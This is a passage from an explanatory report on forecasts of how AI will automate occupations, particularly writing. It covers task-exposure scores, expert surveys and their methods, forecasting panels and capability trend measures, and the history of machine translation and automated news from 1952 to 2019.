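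The human raters' totals for writers and authors were 82.5 per cent when tasks that needed extra software counted at half weight, and 100 per cent when they counted in full. These totals imply that the raters thought a chatbot alone could halve the time for 65 per cent of a writer's tasks, and that software built around it could do the same for the rest. At half weight, interpreters and translators scored 82.4 per cent and public relations specialists 80.6 per cent.

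The researchers rated the tasks themselves, as did people who had already evaluated language models for OpenAI, and GPT-4, the company's newest model. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8 per cent of tasks about whether a chatbot alone would be enough. But each said yes to only about 15 per cent of tasks, so they would have agreed on about 75 per cent if they had answered at random at that rate. They agreed better when extra software counted too, and better still on averages for whole occupations.

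Some of the results are odd, such as animal scientists coming fifth among the occupations that human raters judged most exposed. The raters mostly judged general activities without knowing who did them, and "execute sales or other financial transactions" describes both an online merchant and a casino cashier who hands over money in person. Eloundou and colleagues also doubted whether a list of tasks captures a whole job, since it may omit skills that a worker needs but nobody thinks to write down, which would extend Polanyi's problem from the machines to the data.

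Frey and Osborne used dishwashers and public relations specialists to illustrate their argument in 2013. They thought dishwashers were more at risk because the job needs little social intelligence. But public relations specialists have higher exposure scores than dishwashers, who have no exposed tasks. Frey and Osborne also expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers, while Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed.

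This reversal comes partly from the change of question. A robot could replace dishwashers without using a language model, and a writer whose chatbot halves the time for many tasks may still keep the job. But the 2013 forecast was also wrong about writers, because the obstacle Frey and Osborne had identified to machines doing creative work was gone within ten years.

Writers still rank at the top in newer measures. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the duties listed in job advertisements. Poets, lyricists and creative writers came first, with 0.84 out of 1, followed by writers and authors (0.78) and technical writers (0.78). Dishwashers scored 0.04 and carpenters' helpers 0.05. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compared 754 occupations and found lower exposure in those with worse working conditions, even within the same broad field.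 Moravec would have expected this, but the result follows partly from the method, because the scores measure what software can do and leave out robots.

Two of the assumptions behind such scores matter a great deal. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer language models rate every task in O\*NET, and adjusted the results to fit records of what people use Anthropic's model Claude for. They then counted the Americans who work in occupations with an exposure above one half, giving different amounts of credit to tasks that need extra software:

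| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Workers counted, 2023 scores (millions) | Workers counted, 2026 scores (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 45.0 |

This choice affects the number of exposed workers more than the choice between the two sets of scores does. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no evidence can settle it, because it is a decision about how much credit to give today for software that nobody has built. The ranking of occupations changes less. The old and new rankings are very similar when tasks that need extra software get half credit, and they match much less well only when those tasks get no credit.

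The other assumption concerns what takes up the time in a task. Mouchel and colleagues told their models to split each task into steps and judge it by the longest one. They also gave the models news reports, research summaries and survey data about each job. Together these changes lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31, before any adjustment to the Claude records. The final scores also differ from those of 2023 because the raters and definitions changed. Scores fell most for jobs built around physical work or dealing with people in real time, such as general pediatricians (0.48 to 0.05), and rose most for jobs built around analysis and documents, such as paralegals (0.53 to 0.86). Almost a quarter of the tasks for which people demonstrably use Claude were rated not exposed. Most of these involve some drafting in a job that consists mainly of other work.

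### Exposure and unemployment

Several researchers have checked whether workers in exposed occupations are losing their jobs. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used the 2023 scores and monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025. Workers in exposed occupations, such as programmers, are usually much less likely to claim than construction workers. The gap began to shrink early in 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. But ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022, and claims in the most exposed occupations levelled off after that.

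Frank and colleagues found that interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, explained most of the change. Once they allowed for this, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. They compared their result with a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Both results can be right, because people who never get a first job often cannot claim unemployment insurance. Frank and colleagues tried to cover this gap with the LinkedIn profiles of ten million people. They found that new graduates were entering exposed occupations at lower rates, but that this decline also began before ChatGPT.

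Neither result settles what will happen to writers. The insurance records sort workers into only 22 groups, and writers share one with designers, actors and athletes. Frank and colleagues also say their finding is about the past, because the models have improved a great deal since the data ended.

### The 2023 reappraisal

Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne conceded that computers could now handle online social interaction and creative work that recombines existing ideas, both of which they had thought safe. They now thought copy editors would probably lose their jobs to machines, although in 2013 they had put the probability for editors at 0.055. They also claimed some credit for having listed fashion models as at risk, since companies were by then generating digital ones.

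They still thought that three bottlenecks would limit automation, and that people would keep work that depends on meeting in person, original ideas, or physical tasks in unpredictable surroundings. A language model could write another Batman plot, they said, but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. They also thought error-prone software would remain unacceptable wherever a mistake could kill someone.

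The argument about physical work has held up. Three years later no hospital has replaced its surgeons, and most robots still work in places that someone has arranged for them. The argument about originality is harder to judge. Frey and Osborne didn't say what a machine would have to produce to count as the equal of Bergman, and nobody else has either, so no film could prove them wrong. Geoffrey Jefferson's demand in 1949 for a sonnet written from real feeling has the same problem. Their claim that AI does best where people know what to aim for is better supported. It fits what has happened in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But it also undermines their 2013 estimate that mathematicians had a 0.047 probability of being automated, which they explained by the creative work of developing new principles.

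Frey and Osborne were wrong about the pace of progress. They wrote that the best that language models could do "may not be too far from current models", because developers were running out of text to train them on and the cost was already enormous. But the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time has kept doubling, about every three months since 2024 according to figures that Frank and colleagues cite. Part of this growth came from new training methods, which produced so-called reasoning models. Frey and Osborne had allowed for that with the condition "in the absence of major breakthroughs", which makes their forecast very hard to refute because any later advance can be called a breakthrough.

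They also made a testable forecast about pay. When Uber arrived in a city, drivers no longer needed to know the streets, and a study that Frey co-wrote found that existing drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 per cent as newcomers joined. Frey and Osborne expected language models to do the same to writers, designers and advertising executives, by helping average ones to undercut the best. About as many people, or more, would do the work, but many established workers would earn less. In terms of the four claims, this is a forecast of wide adoption with no fall in employment, so a count of jobs would not show the fall in pay.

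Their sharpest criticism was of counting tasks at all. Lamplighters carried ladders from one gas lamp to the next, and no robot ever did that. Electric lamps first made the job so easy that children could do it on their way to school, and then engineers began switching on whole streets of lamps from a substation. Anyone checking whether a machine could do each of a lamplighter's tasks would have concluded that the job was safe. Frey and Osborne made the same point about switchboard operators.

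The forecasts were only half right about switchboard operators. AT&T's engineers came close in 1917 when they estimated how much of that work would go, because they knew which machine they were going to install and which calls it would handle. Counting tasks goes wrong when a forecaster has no particular machine in mind and imagines one that copies the worker's movements. Many people used to have surgery for stomach ulcers, for example, until drugs, rather than robots that could operate, made most of those operations unnecessary.

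## Forecasts from expert surveys, forecasting panels and measured trends

The two best-known sets of task scores did not come with precise dates. Frey and Osborne wrote "perhaps a decade or two", and Eloundou and colleagues named no years. Other forecasters have estimated dates by asking AI researchers or experienced forecasters, or by measuring how quickly AI systems improve and extending the trend. Some of these dates had passed by December 2026 and can be compared with what happened.

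### How the surveys of AI researchers worked

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, emailed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked when AI would reach a list of milestones, such as writing a bestseller. She and her colleagues reported the answers of 352 researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. By then the list had 39 tasks and four occupations.

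The questions covered only what machines would be able to do, and respondents were instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, called a task "feasible" if one of the best-equipped laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. An occupation counted as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

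AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent for every milestone. In the fixed-probabilities framing, half the respondents saw three probabilities, 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and wrote down how many years would pass before the chance of success reached each one. In the fixed-years framing, the other half saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and wrote down the probability of success within each.

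The researchers then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100 per cent. It has only two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points, and the fit is approximate. It also can't represent an answer of "never", which the researchers replaced with 100 million years in 2023. Finally, they averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50 per cent.

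The averaging has odd effects. In the simplest gamma curve, the probability that a milestone arrives within t years is

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the number of years until the chance is even. Suppose one researcher's m is 10 and another's is 100. After 26 years the first researcher's curve has reached 83.5 per cent and the second's 16.5 per cent, which averages 50. The pair's joint date is therefore 26 years away, although the midpoint of their own dates is 55 years away and neither of them believes in 26. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* acknowledges that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

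This is why one survey can have several dates for the same milestone. For an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller, the 2016 paper gives 2049. The writer Scott Alexander used the median answer instead of the average curve and got 2046. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a similar survey from 2019, gives the date from the 2016 survey as 2059.

### The dates for bestsellers and surgeons

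*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averages experts' forecasts from 2016 and gives the year by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at each task. The years were 2024 for translation, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail work, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for working as a surgeon.

The forecast for the bestseller then moved much earlier. The 2019 respondents said 2034, and the median answer in 2022 was 2032. In 2023 the averaged curve gave an even chance within ten years, and Gizmodo reported the date as before 2030. The surgeon's date moved only slightly earlier. Among respondents whom AI Impacts asked to name a year, the 2023 answers were about six years earlier than the 2022 answers for both milestones, but Grace and colleagues found that the surgeon's date was still later than in 2016. In their 2023 chart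 it comes after a mathematics milestone dated to 2050.

Over seven years, the researchers moved their forecast for the novel at least 16 years earlier, but not their forecast for the surgeon. Herbert Simon and Hans Moravec had both expected machines to take over manual work later than work with symbols. By the end of those seven years, the researchers had seen language models write but had seen nothing comparable from robots.

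The AI researchers surveyed expected their own job to be automated later than the surgeon's. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, 91 chose something in computing or mathematics, 56 something in healthcare and 39 something in the arts, design and media. Vanity may explain why they favored their own field, but people also know the parts of their job that an outsider's list of tasks leaves out.

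### How the wording changed the dates

Asking people when an event will have a 50 per cent chance of having happened should produce the same forecast as asking how likely it is by a given year. Someone who expects an even chance in 20 years should say 50 per cent when asked about 20 years. In 2023 the researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People asked for years put the even chance in 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The first version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says that nobody knows which framing is more accurate.

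Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed the answers much more. In 2023, respondents forecast that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116, 69 years after their date for every task. In 2016 the gap was more than 70 years. The gap makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do all of a surgeon's. Yet the 2023 respondents' forecast was 2047 for every task and some time after 2050 for the surgeon's work.

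The first version of the paper offers several explanations. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or have forecast adoption despite the instructions. They may also have thought that a job is more than the tasks anyone can list. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the definition of the machines forecast for 2047, which includes "every task".

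Many respondents held their views loosely. AI Impacts told participants in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the questionnaire would take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses".

In 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people who gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would match people at everything. The researchers cite this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It also suggests that most respondents formed their views while answering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists the over-representation of optimists and the effect of question wording as risks.

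Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected this to take 74 years, although both groups had read the same research.

### The milestones that have come due

Alexander graded the surveys in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table gives the middle answers for some of the milestones he checked.

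| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Met, as judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2027 | not yet |
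| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | not yet |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | not yet |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | not yet |

The researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast well. Six milestones arrived before their median date and six after, as expected for dates given an even chance. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did badly despite having six more years of evidence, with nine milestones arriving before their dates and none after. Three of the nine, including the poker win, had already happened when they answered. ChatGPT met five more within months of the survey, though respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

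Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right, a few for something easy and about fifty for something very hard, whatever the current year is. If so, the forecast dates should move six years later between surveys held six years apart, whereas they should not move at all if people had firm dates in mind. They typically moved three years later. On this account, the 2016 answers were partly lucky, because the numbers of years that sounded right happened to be right that time.

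The forecast that AI would "outperform" people at translation by 2024 was right by the standard in the survey question, which was translating about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. Language models reached that level for the most widely spoken languages at about the predicted time, though it is much lower than what replacing professional translators would take. The essay forecast was also right, though two or three years too late if one uses the averaged date of 2026. The truck forecast is not due until the end of 2027, and respondents to the 2023 survey had already moved it to about 2035.

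The forecast dates for a machine-written bestseller and for machine surgeons have not yet arrived, and the wording of both milestones will make them hard to score. The novel has to be "good enough" to reach the bestseller list, so a model could meet the milestone with a book that nobody buys. The surgery milestone requires machines to do the whole occupation, so a robot that stitches tissue unaided in a laboratory doesn't meet it.

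The least accurate forecast was about mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that by 2050 an AI could take a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". That was the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's model Claude.

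The phrase about human input is open to some argument. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished human work, which the company denies. But even if the phrase is read generously, the forecast of a date 24 years away was wrong.

### Panels of forecasters

AI researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting. Other projects recruit people who forecast regularly, or survey the same experts repeatedly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey of 339 people from industry, universities and policy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median forecast was that AI would assist in 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. This forecast is about adoption, which the AI Impacts surveys had not covered.

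The panel also gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at about 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter at about 30 per cent or lower. It happened roughly a year after the forecast. The panel was right to think it more likely than not, but was badly wrong about the timing, since a 60 per cent chance over 15 years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year.

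*Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the results, said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. A reader objected that the institute had instead asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to events. An expert certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report.

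Evidence on the accuracy of such panels is mixed. Alexander reports an analysis of Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts and gives more weight to those with better records. Its forecasts beat those of a simple formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The margin was 1.25 points across 1,373 questions and 0.88 points on the 56 about AI, perhaps because the AI questions were harder.

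More recent scoring suggests that most people have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer, and the heads of AI companies predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company heads promised in six months took six to eighteen months to arrive. However, anyone who always predicts rapid progress will score well over 18 months of rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about a single year.

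The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations has persisted despite the change of method. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes writing but not surgery. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming this happens this century.

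### Measuring the length of tasks

A different method asks nobody for an opinion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is two hours.

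The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings beyond 27 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach that horizon in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. At METR's original 2025 estimate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in the middle of 2030.

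Forecasters have been reluctant to extend the faster trend. In April 2026 the best horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Both forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's old figure. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about seven and a half hours by the end of the year. The experts expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, the superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. If the faster trend continued, it would get there in January 2027.

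Forecasts that extend trends can also predict progress too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, checked their own scenario of rapid progress. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, and later revised that estimate to about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, a development forecast for a year ahead takes 16 months. This is a much smaller error than in Simon's chess forecast, which took four times as long as he said to come true.

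The larger weakness is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to a job. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They concluded it was unclear what time horizon this required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how quickly the excess over 1 doubles and extrapolate from that. Uplift is closer to the coverage claim because it reflects everything that still slows the engineers down.

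### Measuring paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that somebody had paid for, which are closer to a real job. It counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for its older model Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

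A hypothetical example shows why that rise could matter for adoption. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $50. A client who tries the AI first spends $70 on every project and another $500 whenever the attempt fails. The average cost is about $558 at a success rate of 2.5 per cent, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly, and about $364 at 41.3 per cent. Trying the AI first saves money above a success rate of 14 per cent, which the best agents passed at some point during those 13 months. At 41.3 per cent, freelancers would lose about two in five projects if clients ordered no more than before.

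The example also shows what the index leaves out. Checking the work may cost a client more than $50, and in some projects an undetected bad result costs far more than the fee. The score covers only the finished product, while freelancers also find customers, work out what those customers want and revise the work when they change their minds. It doesn't cover salaried staff, whose employers can't buy their work one project at a time.

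The index also has no obvious trend to extend. Its score rose sixteenfold in 13 months and can't do so again, because it cannot pass 100 per cent. One common alternative is to extend the odds of success. The odds rose 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 0.7:1, and another 13 months at that rate would bring the score to 95 per cent. But this projection rests on only two data points, and the projects that remain unsolved are probably the hardest.

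In both METR's tasks and the freelance projects, the finished work is delivered as computer files, so researchers can use them to track progress on much of what writers do. For surgeons' manual work, forecasters still depend on surveys like those of 2016 and 2023.

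## Writing by rule and template, 1952 to 2019

In 1952 the computer at the University of Manchester typed love letters using a program by Christopher Strachey, a programmer who worked with Alan Turing. It signed them "M.U.C.", for Manchester University Computer. Most of the software that produced publishable prose over the next sixty years worked in a similar way. People wrote sentences with gaps, and the computer filled the gaps by rule.

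### Strachey's love letters

The program began with two words from a list of greetings, such as "Honey Dear". It then produced five sentences, choosing at random each time between two frames:

- My *adjective noun adverb verb* your *adjective noun*.
- You are my *adjective noun*.

Strachey's program filled each gap with a random word from the right list, which he had compiled largely from *Roget's Thesaurus*. In the longer frame it also chose at random whether to leave out the adjectives and the adverb. When two short sentences came together, it joined them with a colon, because the teleprinter had no comma, and dropped the second "You are". One letter contained the sentence "My sympathetic affection beautifully attracts your affectionate enthusiasm."

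Each added choice of word multiplies the number of possible letters. Ten adjectives and ten nouns make 100 pairs, and Columbia University Libraries put the number of letters possible from a vocabulary of about 70 words at about three hundred billion. The computer typed one letter a minute, so typing them all would have taken more than half a million years.

The program had no information about the recipient, so every letter would have suited anyone equally well. Apart from the rule about the colon, nothing in one sentence affected the next. The program also couldn't tell a good letter from a bad one, or answer the sort of question that Turing wanted to ask a machine about its sonnet. Strachey knew this, and called the method a "rather simple trick" in an article that History of Information's *Christopher Strachey Programs the Ferranti Mark I to Write Love Letters* places in the October 1954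 issue of *Encounter*. He was interested that such a simple plan could produce such varied letters, and he did not predict from it that computers would become authors.

### The Georgetown demonstration

Translation looked more promising, because a translator does not have to decide what to say. On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that turned Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who ran the university's language institute, had arranged the project with IBM. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes how the system worked.

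Its dictionary held 250 Russian items, with stems and endings listed separately. Each item had at most two English equivalents and a set of codes, and six rules determined what the computer did when it reached a code. It handled the Russian for "magnitude of angle", *vyelyichyina ugla*, like this:

1. The first word had only one equivalent, so the computer copied it out: "magnitude".
2. The stem *ugl-* had two equivalents, "coal" and "angle". Its code sent the computer to the next item, the ending *-a*, where another code selected "angle".
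3. The ending *-a* stood for "of". Its code made the computer search the item before it for a particular number. The number was absent, so the computer moved "of" in front of the noun: "of angle".

The rules could look only at neighbouring items. The sixty or so sentences included no negatives, questions or compound sentences. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal", so a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate more sentences of the same shape. The journalists mostly quoted the twenty or so on other subjects, for which the Georgetown team had written dictionary codes to fit the particular sentences.

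Dostert said that the electronic translation of important subjects in several languages "may well be an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three, years". Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature as a whole might need as many as a hundred rules. The New York Herald Tribune gave a similar figure of a hundred rules for 20,000 words, which is 80 times as many words as in the demonstration but only about 17 times as many rules. Dostert was assuming that most of the difficulty lay in the vocabulary, but a larger vocabulary also gives each word more possible meanings and each rule more exceptions.

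Dostert's group abandoned the 1954 coding after examining it for a few months. By then the group had a National Science Foundation grant funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. Hutchins thinks that attracting funds was probably Dostert's more important aim, and that the publicity made good automatic translation seem much closer than it was.

### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on behalf of the three agencies paying for machine translation research. In April 1964 the academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translator or editor. By that standard nobody had yet translated general scientific text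 by machine, and the committee saw no "immediate prospect" of it. The Georgetown project had resorted to human editors in 1962, after eight years of work, and its edited translations cost more than ordinary human translations and took slightly longer.

ALPAC also cited a study that tested people on Russian scientific papers. Compared with readers of a human translation, readers of the Air Force's machine translation did worse on every measure:

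| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing removed most of the errors, but in the earth sciences it barely improved comprehension.

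The machine did not save much money either. Government staff translated Russian for $40 per 1,000 words, the Air Force's machine and its editors for $36, and outside contractors for $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. English translations have more words because Russian has no articles, but even if they ran a third longer, the price would have been about $21 per 1,000 Russian words. Experts also judged the freelancers' text better than the Air Force's.

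ALPAC doubted that anyone needed machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research over ten years, to mechanise what ALPAC called an "already economically depressed industry" of fewer than 5,000 people.

Hutchins objects that ALPAC treated the 1954 demonstration as a working system. The committee printed some sentences from the demonstration beside later output and remarked that the earlier ones were more readable. The comparison was unfair because the Georgetown team had chosen the earlier sentences to suit the program. But ALPAC based its main findings on poor reading-test results and unfavorable prices, not on that comparison.

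The committee was more hopeful about computers that helped translators. At a West German military agency in Mannheim, translators marked the technical terms in a text that they wanted to look up, and a computer printed a glossary of those terms. In a small test, translators with ordinary dictionaries took 66 per cent longer on average than those with the glossary, who also made a third fewer errors.

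Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects. Dostert's forecast was wrong in 1959. If the standard is an untrained bilingual person, it came true about 65 years late, when language models reached that level in the 2020s. The linguist Victor Yngve had told ALPAC he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon, and he was right. ALPAC also found that people took as long to edit machine output as they would have taken to translate the original, yet said they would do the editing for less per word. Many professional translators now edit machine output.

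### Copying, typesetting and spelling

ALPAC mentioned one kind of language work that computers were already doing well, which was justifying and hyphenating newspaper columns. The industry had paid for the development itself, perhaps "because the market was easy to determine". To justify a column, a computer adds up the widths of the letters, ends the line at the last word that fits or breaks the next one with a hyphen, and spreads the leftover space between the words. The New York Times stopped setting type in molten metal in 1978. By then photocopiers had removed much of the need to retype documents, and programs had begun to check spelling.

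Typesetting and spell checking have answers that a machine can test, such as whether a line fits the column or a word is in the dictionary. But a simple spelling checker will accept "form" when the writer meant "from", because both are words. A forecast made in 1960 that computers would take over newspaper production would have been largely right about typesetters and wrong about reporters. Reporters kept writing the articles, with less retyping and fewer people between them and the printed page.

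### How software wrote the news

Companies began selling automated news once enough information, such as match scores and quarterly profits, was available as structured data (data in labelled columns). *Algorithmic Authors* (Wright, 2015) describes the technique behind it, natural language generation, as an old part of artificial intelligence research revived by the growth of data.

The Conversation's *Robo-journalism* reproduces an automated British story about births in Wolverhampton. In official figures, 43.5 per cent of children there had parents in a marriage or civil partnership, against 52.3 per cent nationally, so the story described local parents as less likely to marry before having children. For a city with 60 per cent, the same template would need only the local figures and the words "more likely". One template and a table of 300 places can produce 300 local stories. By 2019 the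 British service RADAR was sending out thousands of stories a week, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Choosing a story's angle, or main point, is harder. The company Narrative Science hired journalists to help its engineers write templates for sports reports. According to Big Think's *In 15 Years, Machines Will Do 90% of Journalism*, the software checked, among other things, whether the win was narrow, whether one player had an exceptional game and whether a losing streak had ended.

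Business stories need the same kind of rule. Suppose a company earns $1.20 a share when analysts expected $1.05, and it earned $1.50 a year earlier. Its profit is 14 per cent above the forecast but 20 per cent down on the year, and someone has to decide beforehand which to report first. If profit fell because a factory burned down, and the data has no column for fires, the story can't mention it. *Robo-journalism's limitations not halting its onward march, report finds* (City St George's, 2017) describes a study by Neil Thurman in which journalists who tried such software complained that its stories lacked context and complexity for this reason. One, a BBC journalist, said they would "never, ever, ever" have written such a story.

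The Associated Press, an American news agency, used the method for reports on company earnings. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how Philana Patterson, an editor who had written thousands of these reports, trained the software, Wordsmith. The Media Online (2015) quotes the agency's Lou Ferrara as saying that the agency produced ten times as many earnings reports as before and freed about 20 per cent of the staff's writing time. If the staff wrote no more of these reports than before, computers wrote at least nine in ten. Ferrara said that reporters used the time for work they hadn't been able to do before.

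Most of the extra stories did not replace work by journalists, who had been covering only about 350 of America's 6,000 public companies, according to Nieman Reports' *The Digital Landscape*. This makes it easier to believe Kristian Hammond, a founder of Narrative Science, who said, "Nobody has lost a single job because of us".

Speed was the other attraction. The Los Angeles Times had a program called Quakebot that drafted a report whenever an earthquake alert arrived. When one tremor woke the journalist who had written the program, he went to his computer, found the story waiting and pressed "publish". The BMJ reported that this took about three minutes. The newspaper also had software that wrote the first paragraph about each homicide in the city, which a reporter then continued. By 2019, estimates quoted in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence-enhanced journalism offers a glimpse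 of the future* suggested that AI could automate about 15 per cent of a reporter's job and 9 per cent of an editor's.

### Kristian Hammond's two forecasts

Hammond was also a professor of computer science at Northwestern University. In September 2011 he told The New York Times that "in five years" a "computer program will win a Pulitzer Prize", and that he would "be damned if it's not our technology". Northwestern Engineering's *Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science Featured in New York Times* gives the full quotation. He was responding to someone else's forecast that it might take 20 years (Narrative Science, 2011). In April 2012 he repeated the forecast to *Wired* and added that computers would write 90 per cent of news stories within 15 years, according to the Canadian journalism site J-Source.

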